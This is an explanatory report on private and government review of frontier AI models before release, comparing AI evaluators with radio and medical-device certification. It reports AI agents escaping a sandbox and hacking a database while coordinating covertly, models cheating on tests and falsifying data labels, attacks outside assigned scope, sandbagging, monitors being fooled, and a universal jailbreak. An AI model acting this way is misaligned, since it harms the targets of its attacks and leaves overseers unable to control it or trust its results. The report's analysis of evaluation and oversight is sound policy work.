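# Private gatekeepers for AI models: delegated review before release under rules set by the state

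## What it means to delegate the review of an AI model

In delegated review, a government writes the rules a product must meet before it reaches the market and licenses private organizations to check products against those rules. Regulators already rely on versions of it for radio equipment, medical devices and aircraft. Calls for outside review of artificial intelligence have also grown. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. The alternative to delegated review is a public agency whose own staff do the checking. Which approach suits the most capable AI models depends on how fast private reviewers work, whether they agree with one another, and whether they stay independent of the companies whose models they examine.

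### Frontier models and the moment of release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its developer is the company that trains it and decides when to release it. Statutes often define frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to define them by capability, because it bears more directly on risk. They count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. The choice of definition affects review before release, because a developer can calculate computing power before training ends but has to test a model to learn its capability, and a boundary based on capability moves every time a rival releases a better model.

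A developer releases a trained model together with safeguards and terms of access. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is available for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. If a reviewer approved "the model" without naming the form, it would be unclear which safeguards the approval covered.

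Release is a natural checkpoint because it is dated and public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the use of this checkpoint to product law, which assumes that development ends before use begins, that harm comes from use outside the company, and that legal duties start at market entry. Frontier models fit these assumptions badly because developers first use them inside the company, to write code and help build the next model. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's documentation. That was six weeks before Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its staff used the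 model widely late in development. Anthropic published the card without putting the model on general sale, so a review required only at general release would not have applied to it.

The copies a company uses internally can also be more dangerous than the product. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give internal systems access to company code and servers that no customer gets. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in July 2026, guardrail-free versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model cheated on a test of hacking ability by escaping their isolated environment and breaking into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosted the answers.

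A state could require review when internal deployment starts, rather than at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. But nobody outside the company sees internal deployment begin, so the regulator would depend on the developer to announce it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two frontier AI laws from 2025, require quarterly summaries about internal use, Kwon and Casper report, while a federal bill from the same year, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be enforced only once a developer releases a system externally. Reviewing models only at release also gives developers a reason to keep their strongest models internal. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated doing that for other reasons,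 according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

After a model is released, developers keep adjusting it and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions no longer hold.

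### The chain of delegation

When a state delegates the review of AI models, it passes the work and some of its authority down a chain. A legislature decides that frontier models need review and sets the aims. A public overseer, usually an agency, turns those aims into rules and licenses private reviewers. A reviewer examines a developer's model or practices and reaches a decision, after which the developer releases the model, fixes it or withholds it. Some schemes have an extra link. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) describes one in WaterSense, the US Environmental Protection Agency's label for water-saving products. The agency approves accreditation bodies, which accredit the certifiers that certify the products.

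Delegated review can fail because the legislature leaves important terms undefined or underfunds the agency that oversees the reviewers. According to Kwon and Casper, SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use the word "extensively" to specify which internal use they cover, but neither defines it. McAllister (2012) points out in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* that an agency that turns to private reviewers because it lacks staff will also lack the staff to supervise them. Supervising reviewers also takes different skills from inspecting companies, so the agency cannot simply reassign its inspectors.

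The overseer can license incompetent reviewers. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried out private certifiers in the farmed-shrimp industry, it found some of them applying other countries' standards despite its instructions. The agency looked for eleven critical skills over 28 audits. Only one was present in every audit, and only three in a majority. The auditor showed an understanding of how to identify and control the relevant food safety hazards in only four audits. Removing a reviewer can also be slow. In 2007 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration told a testing laboratory, Curtis-Straus, that it no longer appeared independent, because its new majority owner also held 32 percent of a manufacturer whose electrical products needed such testing. McAllister found that the agency had still not published a final decision in 2013.

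The difficulty between reviewer and developer is access, because the developer controls the model, the logs and the staff who know where the problems are. A reviewer who sees little of this will tend to check paperwork. McAllister cites research on food suppliers in which auditors mostly verified the suppliers' records rather than examining their practices.

Delegated review is weaker for AI models than for most products because developers may not know what their own models can do. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Brundage and colleagues expect the problem to get worse because more capable systems are more likely to perform poorly on purpose during tests.

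The reviewer also has to pass information back to the overseer. McAllister observes that if the reviewer sends only a yes or a no, the government and the public know far less than a public inspector would have learned.

### Tests, audits, certificates and licences

People use the words "test", "audit", "certification" and "licence" loosely, but the differences between them determine who can stop a release. A test measures how a model behaves under set conditions, such as how often it breaks into a practice computer network. An audit is broader. A qualified outsider systematically examines an organization's records, technology and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate and whether practice meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues describe audits as combining verification (confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training) and evaluation (measuring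 the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it). A certification is a formal declaration that a product or company meets a published standard, and it can be voluntary, as with WaterSense. A licence is permission from the state, without which the activity is unlawful.

A developer may be free to ignore the findings of a test or audit. The test or audit becomes a gate when a statute forbids release without a satisfactory result. Without such a statute, an outside evaluator invited by the developer can embarrass the company but cannot delay the release.

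Reviewers can also examine the model, the developer's safety procedures or the firm itself. A review of a model determines whether this version, with these safeguards, is fit for release, and must be repeated for the next version. A review of safety procedures determines whether the company has a sound way of finding dangers and acts on what it finds. Its conclusions stay valid for longer and can cover internal use, but a company with good procedures can still release a bad model. A review for admission to a market determines whether the firm may do business there at all, as with banks and brokers. Brundage and colleagues lean towards examining the whole organization, reasoning that risk comes from software, hardware and governance in combination. However, such an audit relies much more on judgement than a test does, which makes it harder for two auditors to reach the same result.

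### The arguments over private gatekeepers

The theory of gatekeepers owes much to the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who asked in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent misconduct. He defined gatekeepers as "private parties who are able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". An accountant, for example, can block a fraudulent sale of securities that requires audited figures by refusing to sign the company's accounts. Gatekeeping is useful where punishing the wrongdoer afterwards works badly. This seems true of frontier AI, because a fine imposed after a model has helped someone cause a disaster does not undo the damage and may exceed what the developer can pay. But gatekeeping works only if the developer needs the reviewer's approval and cannot get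 the same approval elsewhere after a refusal, and if the reviewer has something to lose by approving carelessly.

The general argument for delegation is mostly that governments lack the capacity to do the reviews themselves. In 2010 the FDA, with about 1,000 inspectors, visited 6 percent of the 421,000 food facilities on its register, according to McAllister. Private reviewers can offer higher salaries than a civil service can, and the companies under review bear the cost. Massachusetts estimated that its programme for cleaning up hazardous waste would need 519 public employees without private reviewers and 324 with them. McAllister notes that a 2005 study found it running on 165, which may reflect efficiency or inadequate supervision. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) lists better monitoring as another advantage and cites fire safety and kosher food as fields where private certification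 proved reliable after public efforts had stalled. For AI, Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists who can follow the technology, and that private auditing under public oversight avoids concentrating power in one institution. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI and would gain business from such a regime. Faster review is the least certain benefit, because private firms can hire more reviewers when a queue forms only if trained people are available.

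One objection to delegated review is that the reviewer depends on its customer. McAllister describes a reviewer that serves both a company that wants approval and a regulator that wants a thorough review. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a summary of a research review by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, reports that private monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client, could sell it other services, face more competition, are paid directly by the client, or have weaker training. Defenders answer that a lax reviewer will lose its reputation and then its clients. McAllister finds little support for this in financial auditing, where the reward for pleasing a client was immediate and the penalty remote and uncertain. Another objection concerns public accountability. Deciding whether a company complies often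 involves considerable discretion, and officials answer to courts, elected leaders and public hearings in ways that a private firm does not. An agency that stops making these decisions may also lose the expertise it needs to supervise the reviewers. McAllister still favours private verification, provided that the agency audits the reviewers' work.

### Measuring speed, consistency and capture

These arguments are hard to settle in the abstract, but a regulator could measure most of the facts they depend on. Suppose a developer submits a model called Heron to two licensed reviewers, Alder and Birch, on 1 March.

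Speed is the time from submission to decision, including any wait in a queue. Suppose two reviewers, Alder and Birch, each receive a submission on 1 March. Alder decides on 31 March, after 30 days, and Birch, which has a backlog, decides on 10 May, after 70 days. The examinations themselves took 20 and 25 days, so if Birch published only its examination time, it would look almost as quick as Alder. The count should also start when the developer first files, because otherwise a reviewer could shorten its recorded time by sending submissions back as incomplete.

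Consistency is the likelihood that two reviewers would make the same decision about a model. Suppose one reviewer, Alder, approves a model called Heron, while another, Birch, refuses it because Birch's testers found a way round its safeguard against helping with biological weapons. This one disagreement reveals little about their consistency, so suppose they both review the same 40 models. Each approves 36, and they agree on 34, or 85 percent. That is only slightly better than chance, since two reviewers who each approved 90 percent of models at random would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Alder and Birch each refuse four models, but they have only one refusal in common. A central agency may be more consistent. McAllister reports that the Environmental Protection Agency chose to verify greenhouse gas reports itself partly for the sake of consistency, reasoning that it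 would have had to check private reviewers' work for consistency anyway.

Two reviewers can reach the same verdict and both be wrong. A reviewer gives a false pass when it approves a model it should have stopped, and imposes a wrongful hold when it refuses or delays one it should have approved. To find out which error occurred with Heron, the overseer needs a back-check, which is a repeat inspection by somebody else. If a third team also gets round the safeguard, Alder gave a false pass. If Birch's testers had the safeguard switched off by mistake, Birch imposed a wrongful hold. The developer will complain about a wrongful hold the same day, but a false pass can stay hidden until someone repeats the inspection or someone gets hurt.

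Regulatory capture occurs when a reviewer comes to favour the interests of those it reviews, and it shows in false passes that favour whoever pays. A high error rate alone does not establish capture, because an unskilled reviewer also makes mistakes. Suppose the overseer rechecks 20 of Alder's approvals and finds four false passes. In ten of the 20 cases, the developer had chosen and paid Alder. In the other ten, the overseer had assigned Alder and paid it from a common fund. If the false passes are split evenly between the two groups, Alder probably needs better testers. If all four are in the group where the developer paid, money is the more likely explanation, although chance alone would produce that result about 4 percent of the time. With only a handful of frontier releases a year, an overseer might wait a long time for even this much evidence. It would also have to rule out the possibility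 that developers had sent Alder their harder cases, which it could do by assigning models to the two groups at random.

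## How frontier models are reviewed before release today

Developers currently decide whether anyone outside the company examines a frontier model before release. No law requires outside review, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (autumn 2026), and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. The biggest companies still let outsiders review their models, some from private organizations and others from government institutes. A scheme of delegated review would probably have to recruit from both, because few other people know how to do the work.

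### Private evaluators and their deadlines

Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for private verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI agents could do without human permission. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, SecureBio tests knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, and Irregular tests hacking. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose members wrote AEF-1, a voluntary standard for this work.

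Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, and its donors included employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it does accept free use of their models. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had got one of its AI agents to reveal an access key and had then used up about $600,000 of free credits that a developer had given METR. The theft lasted three weeks, partly because METR's normal usage is so heavy that the extra traffic did not stand out. The attacker used only publicly available models, but a reviewer with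 the same weakness could expose an unreleased one.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied the final version, a second version without guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) and written answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to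 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the level of self-improvement that OpenAI calls Critical. An independent measurement had failed, so METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the text. METR understood that they would look only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

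METR's findings gave OpenAI little reason to hold the model back. It was the federal government that restricted or delayed access to GPT-5.6 that summer.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluator Apollo had only three days with a near-final version and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the testing period was so short.

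SecureBio had agreed to five business days with Astra but got four, according to its disclosure, reported by NPR. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit. Its access was otherwise good and included a version without biological safeguards and two versions with them. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had yet recorded on its virology troubleshooting test, according to the results in OpenAI's system card. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought the model should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still let through about one in six. Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

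None of these organizations had a veto. After an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The company published the outside findings along with the model.

Private review is therefore fast, but mainly because the developer sets the deadline. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the companies have all the bargaining power and that only a legal mandate, including rules on how extensive an evaluation must be, would change this. If a statute adopted the 20 business days in AEF-1, a review like SecureBio's would take about three weeks longer, a significant delay for a developer competing with rivals.

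### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR got much deeper access after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, having planned two days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to go through, as well as about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

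The extra visits improved the findings. The team had noted gaps in its data, and OpenAI brought the team back to give it a fuller set of transcripts. The team had also assumed that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. If the team had had only the two days originally planned, the mistake might well have reached the published report.

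Three people could not read this much material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained that the field was using flawed tools to make up for a lack of human time. The inquiry used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. As TNW points out, the tool, the funding and the subject of the investigation all came from OpenAI. The credits were worth about 5 percent of what AVERI had raised at its launch, so few evaluators could afford to pay for such an inquiry themselves.

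OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered, and the scope excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report to the company quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. It also admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again affected some of its judgement calls during drafting. A reviewer with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

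METR had faced the same trade-off earlier in the year with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents running on these models could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considers progress over earlier arrangements. However, each could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

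One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Testing a model at release would not have found this weakness, because it was in Anthropic's internal systems. METR now thinks periodic reviews of a whole company are a much more promising way to assess the risks of misaligned AI than reviews of single models at release.

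### Whom the evaluators depend on

Evaluators have personal ties to developers as well as financial ones. NPR quotes a disclosure in which METR says its free access and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, thinks such ties are probably unavoidable, since people with the right expertise will have met during their careers.

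A more conventional potential conflict of interest arose in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to large companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict. In a review of private monitors, Short and Toffel found that monitors were more lenient when they could sell the client other services, so there is some reason for concern even without evidence that Accenture has been lenient.

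Some evaluators have adopted rules to protect themselves. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment but refuses any funding that depends on the results. It lets a developer identify confidential information for redaction, but not remove unfavourable findings. It also keeps some test questions private so that it can detect a model that has already seen the others. These rules bind only the evaluators that adopt them, and a developer who dislikes them can choose another evaluator.

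In late September 2026 President Trump met the heads of major AI companies and unveiled a document of voluntary commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. NPR took the document as a signal that the government would not regulate for now. The accord may well create more work for evaluators, but each company can still choose its evaluator and negotiate the terms, which evaluators complain about.

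### Executive Order 14409 and the summer interventions

Government review in the United States also began as a voluntary practice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI systems for the federal government under agreements that developers choose to sign. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway accepts that CAISI's security testing may be rigorous but doubts the agency's independence, because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release but did not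 provide for public transparency about the testing.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets out a more formal procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, explain the steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold. The order gave them 60 days, until 1 August.
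2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom it selects in collaboration with the government. Broader release comes later.

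Nobody has to take part, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also defines covered models by their hacking ability alone, so a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside it. The government writes the standard and does the review at public expense, but the order gives it no power to stop a release. Levi and colleagues warn that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner, so participation may be less voluntary than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers decline or if 30 days proves too short. It also points out that the order relies on existing appropriations, so the resources for the new work are unclear.

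Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders can say little about how well the agencies apply it. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no established criteria for trusted partners. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. She wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as third-party assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. This would delegate review to bodies that take no money from developers, since their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Liu concedes that another layer would take time and resources but considers this manageable, as the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

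The administration has also acted outside this procedure, intervening twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the first intervention concerned Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and the second OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic had to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The federal government has therefore acted as a gatekeeper even though its written policy disclaims that role. Officials privately admitted to Axios that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. Improvised holds can be quick, but without a published standard it is hard to predict whether officials would treat a similarly capable model the same way, or to rule out that a company's relations with the White House influenced the decision.

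The heads of the three leading developers now say they want outside scrutiny before release, but they disagree about who should make the final decision. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours a federal agency that could block a model, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Axios reports that critics fear such rules would entrench the biggest companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle a complicated certification process.

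### The UK institute and the European panel

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release on a voluntary basis. In spring 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. It then tested the safeguards that should keep ordinary users from using such abilities. Within six hours its experts had a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model anyway. AISI's review led OpenAI to change its safeguards even though AISI had no legal powers, but a reviewer with power over the release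 could have insisted on checking the changes first.

For GPT-6 Astra, AISI designed a new test based on recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source software. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI also looked for sabotage of AI safety research and found none. However, according to OpenAI's system card, AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well overseers could monitor Astra when it works as an agent. A public body that depends on the developer's consent, as a private one does, does not necessarily get more time.

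The European Union instead has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which dates from June 2026. At least 80 percent of the members must come from the EU and associated European countries. If a general-purpose model presents a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, the panel can issue a "qualified alert", which activates the European Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, TNW reports. The panel's role is closer to raising warnings than to approving models before release, and it is unclear who would pay for an investigation on the scale of METR's.

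### Whether evaluators agree with one another

Developers' reports on new models often leave out details that another evaluator would need, which makes the consistency of reviews difficult to judge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares several reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of questions on biological risk. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Developers also sometimes reported the same test differently, so readers could not safely compare scores between companies.

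GPT-6 Astra offers a better comparison, because several groups examined it at about the same time. OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology questions itself and got a score of 55.8 percent, while SecureBio got 57.8 percent on a pre-release version. These scores are hard to compare partly because SecureBio excludes questions that the model refuses to answer. OpenAI also published a score of 63.1 percent, which counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. If OpenAI had excluded refusals, its score would have been about 60 percent. All of these scores are far above OpenAI's warning level of 31 percent, which it took from the performance of human experts, so the two groups would have reached the same verdict.

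The results on hacking are harder to reconcile. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The browser attack worked after 29 hours on a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours on the official release. The test conditions were very different, since Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and as many as 64 helper agents. But OpenAI's Critical rating depends on what a model can do to hardened targets, so an overseer who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have placed Astra one level lower.

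A similar gap appeared in the tests of Astra's safeguards. Four private organizations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking, and OpenAI then tried to block them. The gap may reflect differences in access and computing power rather than skill. OpenAI let the private testers see which layer of the safeguards had stopped them, but its own team could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time.

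Sometimes evaluators agree only because their estimates are so vague. Two groups tried to measure how hard a problem Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning, which matters because overseers rely on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the answer at problems that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. AISI also found a large jump over earlier models but warned that its estimate may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Measuring consistency properly would require several reviewers to pass or fail the same models against the same threshold, and today's evaluators don't make pass or fail decisions.

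### What the tests can measure

A test's set-up can affect the score about as much as the model does. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, with the standard testing software and nearly 100 percent with a custom adapter (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). A rushed evaluator is more likely to miss the better set-up. OpenAI therefore treats its own test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

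Scoring rules can also decide the verdict. Astra scored 63.3 percent on a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, well below the 80 percent that OpenAI uses as its warning level. It scored 90 percent when refusals were counted as correct answers. Two honest reviewers could therefore reach different verdicts from the same answers. If the state sets the rules for private reviewers, those rules will have to cover details such as how to score refusals.

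OpenAI found other problems only by looking closely at what Astra had done. Astra got full marks on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but in one case it had failed to exploit the given flaw and used a different one it remembered. Some earlier versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test environment to work out how many correct answers a protein test contained. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the original run. Reviewers with less time, or without access to the model's reasoning, would probably miss some of these problems.

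Someone also has to choose the pass mark for each test. OpenAI says this was difficult for several of its new biology tests, and it settled on provisional pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A government agency would face the same uncertainty, and its choice would have legal force. The agency would still have to choose the pass marks if it delegated the tests to private reviewers.

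Test results also may not show much about how a model behaves outside the specific setting of the test, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure they do. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently, which can make a clean result difficult to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR could become more concerned, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think a traditional evaluation before release can settle the matter, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Stosz still regards evaluation results as among the best evidence the industry has about safety. That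 seems right, but being among the best available evidence is a modest standard for a test that would decide whether a company may sell its product.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. The Decoder reports that Level 1 roughly matches the present situation, with limited third-party testing and restricted access to models. An audit at this level examines a particular system for a limited time. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", meaning that countries could rely on it in an international agreement. It requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor.

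Apollo's three days with Astra and SecureBio's four days fit Level 1 well. AISI's review of GPT-5.5 does too, despite the institute's expertise, because AISI could not check the version that OpenAI released. METR's work in 2026 went further in some respects. Its researchers saw internal models and confidential information at four companies, and one of them spent weeks inside Anthropic. Accenture's evaluators may get even closer to Anthropic's daily work.

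But better access alone does not move an audit far up the scale. Any of the four developers in METR's study could have withdrawn without the public knowing. A company with something to hide would have had the strongest reason to withdraw, so an audit on those terms cannot protect much against deception, however much the auditor sees while the company cooperates.

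## Radio equipment and medical devices in the United States: private review beside an agency

Private reviewers of radio equipment in the United States can stop a product's release, a power that today's AI evaluators lack. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) once approved phones, routers and other transmitters itself. Private firms now issue every certification, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities*, an April 2026 order that revised the scheme. Under a 1997 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began using private reviewers for medical devices at about the same time as the FCC did for radio equipment. These device reviewers handle only about 2 percent of submissions on the main route to market, and the FDA still makes every final decision. Both agencies hoped to free their staff for other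 work, so the contrast may help explain when delegation becomes widespread.

### From the laboratory to the shop

Suppose a company wants to sell a baby monitor that transmits over Wi-Fi. The FCC sets limits on the interference a device may cause and the radio energy it may expose people to. The company sends the monitor to a test laboratory, which measures its emissions and writes a report. The company then applies to a Telecommunication Certification Body (TCB), a private firm that reviews the report and decides whether to certify the monitor. Without a certificate, the company cannot lawfully import or sell the monitor. The company chooses and pays both the laboratory and the TCB.

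The TCB must also refuse any equipment on the FCC's Covered List, a list of products the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. When the TCB approves a device, it sends the FCC all the test data and other information it relied on, and the FCC publishes whatever is not confidential. This reporting answers one of McAllister's worries about private verification, that the government would learn only a yes or a no.

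Several organizations oversee the reviewers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) vets American firms that want to become TCBs and passes qualified ones to the FCC, which decides whether to recognize them, according to NIST's *Designation Requirements for U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Telecommunications Certification Bodies (TCBs)*. Accreditation bodies reassess laboratories and TCBs at least every two years. The FCC can withdraw a TCB's recognition for "just cause". The agency counted 39 recognized TCBs, 23 in the United States and the rest in seven countries that have recognition agreements with it.

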